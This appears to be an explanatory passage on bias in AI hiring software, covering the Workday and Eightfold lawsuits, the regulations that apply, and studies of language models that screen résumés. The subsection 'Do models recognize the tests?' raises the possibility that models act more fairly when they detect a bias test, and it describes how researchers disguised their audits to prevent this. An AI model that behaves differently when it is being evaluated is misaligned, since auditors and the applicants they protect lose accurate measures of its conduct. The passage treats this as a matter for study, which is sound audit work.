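Workday first argued that discrimination law covers employers and employment agencies, and that a software vendor is neither. The court dismissed the first version of the lawsuit in January 2024 but let Mobley amend it, according to Proskauer's *Job applicants algorithmic bias discrimination lawsuit survives motion to dismiss*. In July, Judge Rita Lin accepted the theory that Workday could be covered as an agent of the employers using its software. Title VII and the federal laws on age and disability define "employer" to include an employer's agent, and employers may have delegated a traditional part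 of hiring to Workday if they let its software reject applicants or move them forward.

In the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), the judge asked Workday to imagine a vendor that secretly designs a tool to reject everyone who attended a historically Black college. Employers who used the tool without knowing this would not have discriminated on purpose, so if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. She also saw no reason to treat a program differently from a person who does the same work for an employer.

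She rejected the theory that Workday was an employment agency, because Mobley had not adequately alleged that it finds workers for employers. She also rejected the claims that Workday intended to discriminate, as Columbus' BIN 1230 reported in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026). The disparate impact claims went ahead. At this stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so the ruling did not decide whether Workday was anyone's agent or whether its software was biased.

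In May 2025 the judge let Mobley invite other applicants aged 40 or over to join the age claim. Her *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) explains that the plaintiffs only had to make substantial allegations of a shared policy. They pointed to features such as Candidate Skills Match, which compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and labels the match "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Workday said it did not recommend anyone. The judge replied that a "low" label could amount to denying an applicant a recommendation, even if the software could not reject anyone on its own.

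Workday also argued that the law on age discrimination does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims. The judge disagreed, and in July 2026 she refused to let Workday appeal that point before the case ends, according to Law360's case page *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

On June 22, 2026, the judge also allowed claims under California's anti-discrimination law (Maatman, Brown and Underwood, 2026, *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*). Because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, she held that the law can apply even to applicants who live elsewhere. She also held that Workday could be liable for its own conduct, whether or not the employers were. A vendor that serves thousands of employers could therefore face a single state's law for all of them.

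The same ruling allowed the plaintiffs to pursue a claim that the software uses signs of illness, such as medical leave, as proxies for disability. The judge dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants without considering its merits, because the plaintiffs had added it without permission. Workday denies all the claims. It told Reuters that its tools look only at qualifications and that it tests them rigorously to confirm they do not harm protected groups (*Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, Reuters via Claims Journal, 2026).

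The plaintiffs have not been able to see those tests. On May 29, 2026, a magistrate judge ruled that attorney-client privilege protected the bias-testing data, because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026), in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, advise other companies to put lawyers in charge of testing so that privilege can protect their data too. This is sensible advice for a company, but it means outsiders may be unable to read the most informative audits.

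The magistrate judge also ruled that Workday did not have to produce its customers' applicant data, because the company had no legal right to obtain it on demand. Some employers had told the plaintiffs to ask Workday for the data. The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's reports to the government on its own workforce.

In September 2026 the plaintiffs asked to turn their race, sex, age and disability claims into class actions. They cited testimony that employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. These totals show how many people the case could affect, but they are not broken down by group or by whether the AI features scored the application.

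Workday opposed the request on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI scored most of these people. Workday also says that plaintiffs reported the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

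That comparison weakens the plaintiffs' personal accounts, but it does not test for disparate impact, because it includes only plaintiffs and most applications fail anyway. A proper test would compare older and younger applicants, both at employers that had the feature on and at employers that had it off. If the impact ratio for older applicants to similar jobs was 0.90 with the feature off and 0.70 with it on, the feature would be a likely cause of the difference. According to Workday, the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, because the data they obtained did not include it.

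The hearing on both requests is set for March 9, 2027. After almost four years, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone.

### A lawsuit under credit reporting law

In January 2026, Erin Kistler and Sruti Bhaumik sued Eightfold AI, another hiring software company, in a California court, on a claim that doesn't require proof of a gap between groups. They allege that Eightfold collected information about applicants and gave employers a score from 0 to 5 predicting how well each applicant would fit the job. They argue that this is a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, a 1970 law that also covers background checks for jobs. If so, applicants would have the right to see the report and dispute mistakes. Eightfold denied the allegations.

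These plaintiffs do not need other applicants' data, which has been hard to get in the Workday case. But winning would not necessarily make hiring more equal. An applicant could correct a wrong job title and still get a low score because of an accurate detail that acts as a proxy for race. Access to the reports could help researchers and lawyers find such proxies if enough applicants shared theirs.

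### The federal dispute over disparate impact

President Trump's Executive Order 14281, signed in April 2025, made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability as far as the law allows and told agencies to give such cases low priority. The EEOC later told its staff to close complaints that relied only on disparate impact by the end of September 2025. The agency had supported Mobley in 2024, citing guidance on AI hiring tools that it later deleted, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

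The order's supporters argue that a difference in outcomes is not discrimination. Groups can differ in experience, training or interest in a job, they say, and an employer that applies one rule to everyone has treated them equally. They also argue that the doctrine pushes employers toward quotas. Defending a lawsuit is expensive even for an employer that would win, so the cheapest protection is to select people from each group at equal rates. An employer that does this by considering race has committed disparate treatment.

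Defenders of the doctrine reply that a gap only starts the case, because the employer can still justify the practice. They add that Title VII already bans adjusting test scores, the simplest way to reach a quota. They also argue that looking for intent can't catch some discrimination, because an employer that wants to exclude a group can choose a neutral-looking rule, and a program trained on prejudiced decisions has no intent. In the Workday case, the claims of intentional discrimination failed early, so without disparate impact the federal case would probably have ended in 2024.

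If an honest employer can defend itself cheaply by showing that a test predicts performance, it has little reason to adopt a quota. Software helps because searching for an equally accurate model with a smaller gap between groups costs much less than redesigning a physical test or retraining recruiters. Critics may still object to that search because it looks at group results.

An executive order cannot repeal a statute, so private plaintiffs can still bring disparate impact claims under Title VII. The loss of federal enforcement matters mainly because the EEOC can demand records during an investigation, before any lawsuit. The Workday case shows how hard it is for applicants to get those records.

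### State rules and the EU AI Act

States have continued to regulate hiring software, and the European Union has written much broader rules. Several of these laws have changed or started late:

| Rule | Starts | Main effect on employers |
|---|---|---|
| California civil rights regulations | October 1, 2025 | Must keep automated hiring data for four years; bias testing can count as evidence |
| Illinois HB 3773 | January 1, 2026 | Must tell applicants about AI; may not use AI that has a discriminatory effect, or ZIP codes as a proxy |
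| Connecticut SB 5 | October 1, 2026 | May not use AI as a defense against a discrimination claim |
| Colorado's replacement AI law | January 1, 2027 | Must give notice, explain adverse decisions and offer human review |
| EU AI Act, employment duties | December 2, 2027 | Must assign human oversight, monitor the system and inform workers |

California's record-keeping rule helps in these cases because nobody can calculate selection rates once the applications have been deleted. The state's testing rule also gives employers a reason to reveal good results. An employer that relies on its tests in court will generally have to let the other side examine them.

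In 2024, Colorado passed the most ambitious state law. It would have required employers to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess their systems' effects every year. The legislature postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law that drops those duties. Illinois instead bans employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect, but doesn't tell them how to test for it.

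The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies software that targets job advertisements, filters applications or evaluates workers as high-risk. Developers of this software will have to examine training data for possible bias, document how the system works and design it so that people can oversee it. The Act also lets them, under strict conditions, use sensitive data such as race to detect and correct bias. This removes one obstacle to the technical repairs, which need such data. For most hiring software, developers will check their own compliance, without an outside auditor.

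These duties were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament and member states agreed in May 2026 to a new start date of December 2, 2027. The Act's ban on software that infers emotions in the workplace has applied since February 2025.

### The EU's Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act applies its strictest rules to platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, including Facebook, LinkedIn and X. Each platform must assess at least once a year whether its design, including its ranking and advertising systems, creates serious risks to fundamental rights such as freedom from discrimination. It must take reasonable steps to reduce the risks it finds. An outside auditor checks each year whether the platform has met its duties, and the platform publishes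 reports on the risk assessment and the audit. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6% of its worldwide annual revenue.

The Act does not define a measure of discrimination comparable to the impact ratio. A platform can describe a risk and list its policies without reporting how many women saw a job advertisement or how often its software removed harmless posts in a minority language. An auditor can then confirm, without measuring either figure, that the platform carried out an assessment.

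Giving researchers access to data may prove more useful. Platforms must let qualified researchers study publicly available data, and since October 2025 researchers have also been able to apply for internal data through national regulators. A team could, for example, request the results of LinkedIn's tests of whether posts by men and women get equal reach. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing access to public data.

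The Digital Services Act bans advertisements targeted using sensitive data such as race or religion. In 2024, LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in Europe target people by their LinkedIn groups, after campaigners complained that this could reveal such traits. Like Facebook's earlier limits on targeting, this change does not affect ad delivery. The Dutch and French decisions against Meta's delivery of job ads came from equality bodies applying discrimination law, and the Commission appears to have made no comparable decision under the Act.

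### Did any of this reduce bias?

There is no good evidence that Local Law 144 made hiring more equal. There are no ratios from before the law to compare with the published ones, and employers could largely choose whether to publish. A better study would compare how impact ratios changed after July 2023 in New York City and elsewhere, using companies that hire for the same jobs in both places. Nobody appears to have published one. Such a study would also have to include employers that dropped their tools, because their recruiters may have treated applicants more or less equally than the software did.

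The iTutorGroup case led to compensation, and the Workday case has produced important rulings on who can be liable. Vendors may have improved their products to avoid being sued, but the tests that could show this are often confidential. The state rules are too new to assess or have not taken effect, and the EU's employment duties are still a year away.

The settlement over Meta's housing ads is supported by much better evidence, because it set numerical limits on skewed delivery and independent researchers could test the correction. An audit law could similarly require employers to report the same measure every year, at the cutoff they actually use, and to explain or correct any large gap. A numerical target for hiring would be much harder to defend in the United States because critics would call it a quota.

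## Language models that judge job applicants, from 2023

Older hiring software usually learned from an employer's own records. A large language model can screen applicants without those records because it has already learned from general text what résumés and job descriptions look like. This makes screening cheap for employers that never had enough data to train a program. It also means employers that choose the same model may get the same bias, whatever their hiring history.

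### Two ways to screen

In the first method, matching, the model turns the job description and each résumé into embeddings. These are like the ones Caliskan and colleagues tested for stereotypes, except that each represents a whole document instead of a word. The model produces only the embeddings, with no written assessment or reasons. The software then calculates the cosine similarity between the job description's embedding and each résumé's, and the employer looks at the résumés with the highest values, perhaps the top 10%.

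In the other method, the employer gives the model a job description, a résumé and an instruction, such as "answer yes or no: should this person get a phone interview?" The instruction could also be to score the résumé out of 100 or choose between two candidates. Anyone with access to a chatbot can do this.

Models used for matching usually get extra training that moves related documents closer together and unrelated ones further apart. Chatbots go through post-training instead, so a result for one kind of model may not hold for the other.

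### The first tests

Early tests of chatbots gave conflicting results. According to *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), Veldanda and colleagues repeated part of the Boston and Chicago résumé experiment on a few models in 2023 and detected no bias by race or sex. But the résumés also differed in education and experience, which made the effect of race hard to isolate. *The Silicon Ceiling* (2024) tested how OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored résumés with 32 different names and found some biases that followed stereotypes.

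*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested for bias in how language models match résumés to job descriptions. It used 554 résumés and 571 job descriptions from nine occupations. Wilson and Caliskan gave each résumé a first name typical of Black women, Black men, white women or white men, and the surname Williams, which is about equally likely to belong to a Black or a white American.

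They tested three matching models, all built on Mistral-7B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. For each job, they selected the 10% of résumés with the highest cosines and checked whether one group appeared significantly more often than the other. Three models and nine occupations made 27 tests for each comparison:

| Groups compared | First group favored | Second group favored | No significant difference |
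|---|---|---|---|
| White and Black names | 85.1% | 8.6% | 6.3% |
| Men and women | 51.9% | 11.1% | 37.0% |
| White men and Black men | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| White women and Black women | 48.1% | 25.9% | 26.0% |
| Black women and Black men | 66.7% | 14.8% | 18.5% |

These percentages are easy to misread because they are shares of tests, not of applicants. The models did select résumés with Black men's names, but in none of the 27 tests did they select significantly more of them than of white men's. In a later summary, *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening*, Wilson and Caliskan (2025) described this result as Black men's names being selected "0% of the time" compared with white men's. The tests favored white names 85.1% of the time, but this doesn't mean that white applicants would get 85.1% of interviews. Every statistically significant gap counts the same, whatever its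 size, so no one can calculate an impact ratio from these figures.

The result also depended on how common the names were. For the main test, Wilson and Caliskan chose white names that appeared about 5.5 times as often in a large collection of text as the Black names, to reflect the sizes of the two populations. When they used white names that were about as rare as the Black ones, the result reversed, with Black names ahead in 51.9% of tests and white names in 22.2%.

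The models may therefore have reacted largely to how familiar a name was. Rarity would still act as a proxy for race if Black applicants more often have names that are rare in text, but it would also hurt white applicants with unusual names. Another researcher could get a different result by choosing other names. A small effect can change who makes the top 10%, because résumés from the right occupation had cosines only about 0.04 higher on average than résumés from the wrong one.

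None of this shows how chatbots judge applicants for employers, and by 2024 some tests of that showed bias in the opposite direction. In *JobFair*, Wang and Wu (2024) reported that seven of ten models were significantly biased against men in at least one industry, most strongly in healthcare. In *Auditing large language models for race & gender disparities*, Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2025) found that models slightly favored women and non-white candidates. They suspected that the cause was post-training, which developers use partly to correct bias.

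### Fourteen models and the same question

Gao and colleagues tested whether the direction of bias had changed over time by asking 14 models released from May 2023 to April 2026 the same question. They made four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 entry-level job postings, or 24,024 pairs in all. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The researchers gave the model one candidate at a time and had it answer "yes" or "no" to whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

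Most pairs got the same answer twice and so contributed nothing to the gap. With GPT-3.5, the only model from 2023, the white candidate alone got a "yes" in 953 pairs and the Black candidate alone in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 = 0.0212, or 2.12 percentage points in favor of white names

To rule out chance, the researchers used McNemar's test, which looks only at the pairs with different answers:

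χ² = (|953 − 443| − 1)² / (953 + 443) ≈ 186

If names made no difference, this number would exceed 3.84 only about 5% of the time.

None of the 13 later models significantly favored white names. Nine significantly favored Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two of the nine results would no longer count as significant after a correction for testing so many models. For sex, the researchers compared 48,048 pairs on each of 13 models. GPT-3.5 favored men, ten models favored women and two showed no significant gap. Some of the results were:

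| Model | Released | Racial gap, in points | Gap by sex, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 2023 | 2.12 for white names | 1.92 for men |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2024 | Not significant | 5.80 for women |
| GPT-4o mini | 2024 | 0.61 for Black names | 1.85 for women |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 3.01 for Black names | 0.84 for women |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 2025 | 1.04 for Black names | 2.12 for women |
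| GPT-5.4 mini | 2026 | Not significant | Not significant |
| GLM-5.1 | 2026 | 1.60 for Black names | 0.67 for women |

GPT-3.5's racial gap almost equals the 2.1 percentage points that Kline and colleagues found among large US employers. But those employers contacted about a quarter of applicants, while GPT-3.5 answered "yes" for 91%, so its relative gap in "yes" answers was only about 2%, compared with 9% for the employers. The relative gap is larger for rejections, since GPT-3.5 rejected roughly 10% of Black candidates and 8% of white ones.

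Most of the gaps would easily pass the four-fifths rule. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, an Anthropic model from March 2024. It answered yes for about 25% of candidates overall, and with a gap of 5.8 points, that works out to yes for roughly 22% of men and 28% of women. The impact ratio for men is about 0.79, so a real employer with these results would have evidence of adverse impact against men.

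The evidence that bias changed direction is weaker than the evidence about the newer models. The test included only one model from 2023, so it cannot show that language models of that time generally favored white men. OpenAI's models went from favoring white names to slightly favoring Black names to no significant gap. This pattern fits Gao and colleagues' hypothesis that post-training first overcorrected and then improved, but they did not test it. Many of the models were also small, inexpensive versions, and the researchers turned off hidden reasoning in the newer OpenAI models, although an employer might leave it on.

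### Before and after post-training

Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026) directly tested the effect of post-training in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, where "alignment" means post-training. They tested 29 models, 20 with post-training and nine without. Some developers release a model both before and after post-training, which let the researchers compare ten such pairs.

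They used US government data to create 100 candidates for each of 177 occupations, which cover nearly half of American jobs. Each candidate's résumé came in eight versions, which stated the person's sex, whether they were Black or white, and whether they had a disability. Each model made 70,800 choices between two candidates for the same job.

Unlike in an ordinary paired test, the two candidates also had different qualifications. The researchers separated the effects with a regression:

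log(chance of choosing i / chance of choosing j) = β₁ × difference in sex + β₂ × difference in race + β₃ × difference in disability + effects of qualifications and order

For the 20 models with post-training, the coefficient for being a woman was 0.119, so the models chose women about 13% more often than otherwise identical men (e^0.119 ≈ 1.13). In a choice between the two, the woman would be chosen about 53 times in 100. The models chose Black candidates 8% more often than white ones, and disabled candidates 6% less often than those who reported no disability.

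Being a woman helped an applicant about as much as an extra year of education. A year of work experience helped more than four times as much, so qualifications still decided most choices.

All 20 models favored women and 18 favored Black candidates. They disagreed about disability, where some models showed an advantage and others a penalty. The table shows the ten matched pairs and the human results that the researchers used for comparison:

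| Group | Models before post-training | Models after post-training | Human employers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | +3% | +13% | +4% |
| Black candidates, compared with white | +2% | +10% | −32% |
| Disabled candidates, compared with non-disabled | −3% | −8% | −41% |

On the regression's scale, post-training increased the advantage for women by 396%, the advantage for Black candidates by 413% and the penalty for disabled candidates by 152%. These percentages are large partly because the starting values were so small. Before post-training, the models chose almost at random, and qualifications also had little effect on their choices. Post-training increased the weight of every qualification by 235% to 352%.

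Much of the amplification may therefore come from the models answering less randomly. Being a woman carried the same weight as 1.2 years of education before post-training and 1.3 years after it. The weight of being Black rose from 0.9 to 1.0 years, while the penalty for disability fell from 1.6 to 0.9 years. Relative to grades, however, the weight of sex rose by about 40%.

An employer that uses a finished model will see the larger gaps, whatever their cause. But the models already leaned slightly toward women and Black candidates before post-training, which makes it less likely that post-training alone explains the difference between GPT-3.5 and later models. That explanation is still possible, because none of the matched pairs included a model as old as GPT-3.5.

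### Why disabled candidates fared worse

Wang and colleagues found that models gave women, Black candidates and disabled candidates more credit than others for the same general skills. Post-training increased this extra credit, but among candidates with average qualifications, the increase was nearly four times as large for women as for disabled people. When a résumé listed no work experience, and so gave no evidence of those skills, post-training made the models harsher toward all three groups.

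To find out why post-training helped disabled candidates least, the researchers looked at the training data for Olmo 3, the only model family in the study whose data is fully public. Of 110,295 examples meant to teach safe behavior, about 5.8% mentioned gender, 5.1% race and 4.6% disability. Among examples about how people perceive or treat a group, disability was 22% less common than gender and 33% less common than race. Among examples that argued for a group's equality, the gaps were 34% and 40%.

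The researchers also looked inside the models, which process text in layers that each pass a list of numbers to the next. They changed one stated trait, such as "no disability" to "disability", and measured how much this moved the numbers toward choosing that candidate. They compared these effects before and after post-training. At the last layer of the larger Olmo 3 model, post-training changed the effect of being a woman by +0.27, of being Black by +0.44 and of being disabled by −0.08.

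This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is a correlation. The internal measurements show where the model treats the groups differently, but not whether the training examples caused the difference. A direct test would be to add more examples about disability, retrain the model and see whether the penalty shrinks. The researchers did not do this, and they could examine the training data of only one model family.

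### How the models compare with human employers

The human figures come mainly from an analysis of 169 experiments in several countries, published between 2005 and 2020. Other experiments found smaller gaps, such as the 9% racial gap that Kline and colleagues reported. In an American experiment on disability, employers showed interest in disabled applicants 26% less often. The models still did better than employers on both measures. They also favored women more than employers did.

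An important weakness of the comparison is that the models read an explicit statement of race, while most applicants do not write their race on a résumé and the experiments on racial bias in human hiring usually signaled it with a name. As with dialect, a model may respond favorably when someone states their race but still react badly to subtler signs of it. Subtle signs of disability can also hurt an applicant. Wilson and Caliskan cite an experiment in which ChatGPT ranked a résumé that mentioned a disability-related award highest in only 25% of cases, even though the award was an extra achievement.

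Wang and colleagues also point out that a minority of employers account for much of the discrimination by humans, so an applicant rejected by one of them may do better elsewhere. If most employers use language models with the same preferences, applying elsewhere will help less.

### Black men and GPT-3.5

In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models*, An, Huang and colleagues (2024) found a disadvantage that a simple comparison of Black and white applicants can hide. They asked GPT-3.5 to score about 361,000 fictitious résumés for entry-level jobs from 0 to 100, with randomly assigned names, education, skills and experience. Compared with similar white men, the average scores were:

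- 0.38 points higher for Black women
- 0.22 points higher for white women
- 0.30 points lower for Black men

Black applicants overall scored only 0.07 points lower than white applicants, because the higher scores of Black women nearly canceled out the lower scores of Black men. If an employer required a score of at least 80, about 35% of applicants would get an interview. Black men would be 1.4 percentage points less likely to get one than similar white men, while Black women would be 1.7 points more likely. These gaps are too small to violate the four-fifths rule, but they could affect many people if employers used the model widely.

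The study later grew to five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025), all five gave women higher scores, and most gave Black men lower scores than white men.

Gao and colleagues did not report the racial gap separately for men and women, so their averages could hide a penalty for Black men in some newer models. Wang and colleagues checked whether the gap differed by gender and found that their models favored Black men over white men about as much as they favored Black women over white women. Their models were newer on the whole, but the researchers also stated race outright instead of using names, and either difference could explain the result.

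The two tests of GPT-3.5 also gave opposite results on sex. The model favored women when An and colleagues asked it for a score, and men when Gao and colleagues asked it for a yes or no. The résumés and instructions also differed, and researchers have since examined how much the form of a test can affect its result. In *Fragile preferences*, GPT-4o mini chose women 54.8% of the time, but the order in which it read the two candidates affected its choices far more than their sex did. It is doubtful that language models favored men in 2023 and then changed, because the only 2023 model in the later comparison had already favored women in another test.

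### Higher salary estimates for men

A model that favors women for interviews may still suggest paying them less. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. Five models estimated a salary for each version, once in the role of an ordinary recruiter and once in the role of a senior expert trained in fairness.

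In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men, by 0.98% to 2.82%. The gap ranged from $756 to $2,715 a year. Differences by race varied much more from model to model.

The men's and women's versions of the résumés differed in wording as well as in names and pronouns. The men's had words such as "decisive" and "technical lead", while the women's had words such as "empathetic" and "people manager". To separate the effects, the researchers took 300 résumés and also tried men's names with the women's wording and women's names with the men's wording. They left out GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had retired by then.

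The wording associated with men raised the estimate in all eight remaining combinations, by 1.0% to 2.9%. A man's name, title and pronouns clearly raised it in only four of them, by 1.2% to 2.0%. In those four, the name, title and pronouns accounted for about a third to three-fifths of the total gap, and the wording accounted for the rest.

The part of the gap due to wording is harder to judge. "Technical lead" and "people manager" can describe different jobs, so a model could reasonably attach different salaries to them. But if men and women tend to describe the same work differently, the wording is also a proxy for sex. Wilson and Caliskan cite research in which women's résumés more often contained words such as "cared" and "volunteered", while men's more often contained words such as "repaired" and "competed". Removing names would leave this part of the gap in place.

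The models may also have been predicting what employers pay instead of judging what the candidate deserves. If so, a lower estimate for women could accurately reflect unequal pay, and an employer that used it to make an offer would continue the inequality.

Keita and colleagues tested fairly old models: GPT-3.5, GPT-4o mini (from July 2024), two small models from the Llama and Mistral families, and a larger one from DeepSeek. Their results therefore do not show that the newest models estimate higher salaries for men. GPT-4o mini estimated higher salaries for men but preferred women when Gao and colleagues asked it about interviews, so the same model can favor women at one step and men at another.

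### The advantage of an AI-written résumé

Applicants use language models too, which has created a bias that older hiring software did not have. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether models prefer résumés they have written. They used 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were common. Each model read a résumé without its opening summary and wrote a new summary. It then chose the stronger of the human summary and its own.

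The researchers measured a model's preference for its own summaries by subtracting the rate at which it chose the human summary from the rate at which it chose its own. GPT-4o's preference was 82 percentage points after they adjusted for length, style and how closely each summary matched the rest of the résumé. That is equivalent to choosing its own summary 91% of the time and the human one 9% of the time. The other large models had preferences of 67 points or more. The preference was much weaker in small models and absent in the smallest.

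The AI-written summaries might have been better in ways that a statistical adjustment might not capture, so the researchers asked 18 people to compare some of the summaries. GPT-4o and two other models consistently chose their own version even when the people had preferred the human one. Most models also favored their own version when they had only polished a person's summary, which is closer to how many applicants use these tools.

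There is less evidence that the models favored their own writing in particular. When they compared their own summaries with another model's, the preference for their own was much weaker and sometimes reversed. After the adjustment, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 12 points, but GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. The researchers did not ask a model to choose between a human summary and one by a different model, so the models' large preference for their own summaries over human ones could be a preference for AI writing in general.

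Xu and colleagues then simulated shortlisting in 24 occupations. Each time, a model chose four résumés from ten, five with summaries written by humans and five with summaries the model had written for the same candidates. They report that candidates with AI-written summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist, with the largest advantages in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Real applicants would probably gain less if the rest of the résumé varied too. Simple changes to the screening process reduced the preference considerably.

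Using AI to write a résumé can become a proxy for a protected trait if some groups do it more than others. Suppose a screen passes 50% of applicants with AI-written summaries and 35% of the rest, and that 60% of younger applicants and 30% of older ones use AI. The screen will pass 44% of the younger applicants and 39.5% of the older ones, an impact ratio of 0.90, even if the two groups are equally qualified. The effect could also help a protected group. For example, applicants who write English as a second language may gain the most from a tool that rewrites their summaries. An audit that compares only selection rates by sex and race, as New York City's law requires, could miss the bias if men and women of every race used AI equally often.

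## Testing and correcting language models, from 2024

Tests of language models give conflicting results about which applicants are at a disadvantage. The models may differ, or the tests may be measuring different things. Wharton's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes two methods that Gaebler, Goel and colleagues tried on 11 models. Impact ratios showed some disparities but were too imprecise to support a firm conclusion. Paired tests, which changed only names and pronouns, gave clearer results. They showed gaps of a few percentage points, which persisted when the researchers changed the instructions.

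Paired tests are more precise than comparisons of separate groups because they compare two versions of the same résumé. If d is the share of pairs in which the two versions get different answers and n is the number of pairs, the standard error of the gap is about √(d/n). With 1,000 pairs and 5% different answers, that is 0.7 percentage points. For two separate groups of 1,000 applicants each, half of whom pass, it is 2.2 points. But even a precise result may apply only to the way the auditor asked the question.

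### The same candidates in three formats

In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) tested whether a pattern found in a study of charitable aid also appeared in hiring, lending and emergency medicine. In the earlier study, models had favored minority applicants when rating aid requests one at a time but penalized some of them when ranking requests side by side. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, using 12 fictitious profiles for each field and giving each profile 40 different names. The models either rated an application from 1 to 5, answered yes or no, or ranked four applications, with ties allowed.

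The researchers planned 36 comparisons, which covered three minority groups against white applicants and women against men in each field and format. None was statistically significant after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, the models accepted 56% of applications, and the rates for Black and white names differed by 0.2 percentage points. A true gap of more than about half a percentage point is unlikely for these profiles. Applications with Black names did get ratings 0.047 points higher on the five-point scale, which may be a small real advantage.

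To check whether their analysis could have missed a gap, Vohra and Ravikiran planted disparities of known size in the medical rankings. The analysis measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and one of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not distinguish disparities of 0.10 and 0.05 from zero. The penalty in the charity study was only 0.067 places, so the researchers collected 12,000 more ranking results for hiring. These made a penalty of more than 0.052 places against Black names unlikely. The lending and medical tests were not precise enough to rule out a penalty as large as the one in the charity study.

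The study signaled race and sex only through names and used only 12 profiles per field. The instructions were very short and gave no details about the employer. The planted disparities show that the statistics worked, but not that the questions would reveal any bias a model has.

The researchers also discovered that their schedule had mistakenly assigned Black names to weaker applications. Under the original instructions, these averaged 2.96, compared with 3.39 for applications with white names. This made applications with Black names appear to score 0.32 points lower when the researchers reworded the instructions. When they compared the same applications, the effect of the new wording was only 0.01 points.

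### Do models recognize the tests?

If a model is more careful when it recognizes a test, the test will underestimate its bias. Vohra and Ravikiran showed each model some of its own past requests in a new session and asked what they were for. When a request contained four applications that were identical except for names from four racial groups, the models always picked "a test of fairness or demographic bias" from a list of possible purposes. When asked to answer in their own words, they gave a similar answer 89% of the time. But they did so just as often when the applications differed only in a hobby or a neighborhood, so the otherwise identical text alone may have revealed that the request was a test.

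The researchers disguised other requests by using four applications of different quality. Each racial group appeared equally often at each level of quality and in each position. When the models chose the purpose of a request from a list, they called 70% of the disguised requests fairness tests, but they also chose that answer for 74% of similar requests in which race did not vary. When they described the purpose in their own words, they called only 2% of the disguised requests fairness tests. The list had apparently suggested the answer, and the disguise worked well. Neither question can show whether a model had considered the purpose while it was ranking the applicants.

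The models gave equal ranks every time to applications that differed only in name or only in hobbies. This result does not show how they would rank real applicants, who also differ in their qualifications.

### Forced choices and the order of candidates

An auditor can prevent ties by forcing the model to choose, but this can create a misleading result. *Beyond the Name* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) tested nine freely available models on 620 résumés for professional jobs in Sydney. When ties were forbidden, the models selected minority versions at 0.39 times the rate of Anglo-Australian versions, which looks like severe adverse impact. When ties were allowed, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of pairs, and the disparity disappeared. In a separate test, the models scored each résumé out of 100, and the average difference between minority and Anglo-Australian versions was less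 than 0.13 points.

Chen and Xiao attribute the low ratio to the forced-choice format, in which the models mostly chose whichever candidate came first. But an employer with one interview slot left also has to choose, and if its software breaks ties by asking the model to pick someone, applicants will face the same forced choice. An audit should therefore break ties the way the product does.

The order in which candidates are listed affects their ranking even when ties are allowed. In Vohra and Ravikiran's disguised rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's rank by 0.11 places. Measured in standard deviations, this was about twice the largest effect of race or sex, though the difference could be due to chance.

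Other models favor the end of the list. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) gave four models pairs of résumés in which one candidate was clearly better qualified. All four chose the stronger candidate much more often when that résumé came second. When it came first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose the stronger candidate less than half the time. An employer cannot correct this with a fixed adjustment, because the direction of the bias depends on the model and the task.

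The remedy is to ask the model again with the order reversed and average the results. Suppose a model chooses the stronger of two candidates 45% of the time when that person is listed first and 90% when listed second. The average is 67.5%, and neither candidate gains from their place in the list. Roy and colleagues tested all 24 possible orders of four candidates. Fifteen candidates have more than a trillion possible orders, but 15 rotations of the list put everyone in every place once. *Towards Position-Robust Talent Recommendation via Large Language Models* (2026) found that the letters used to label candidates can also affect the result, so the software should vary those too.

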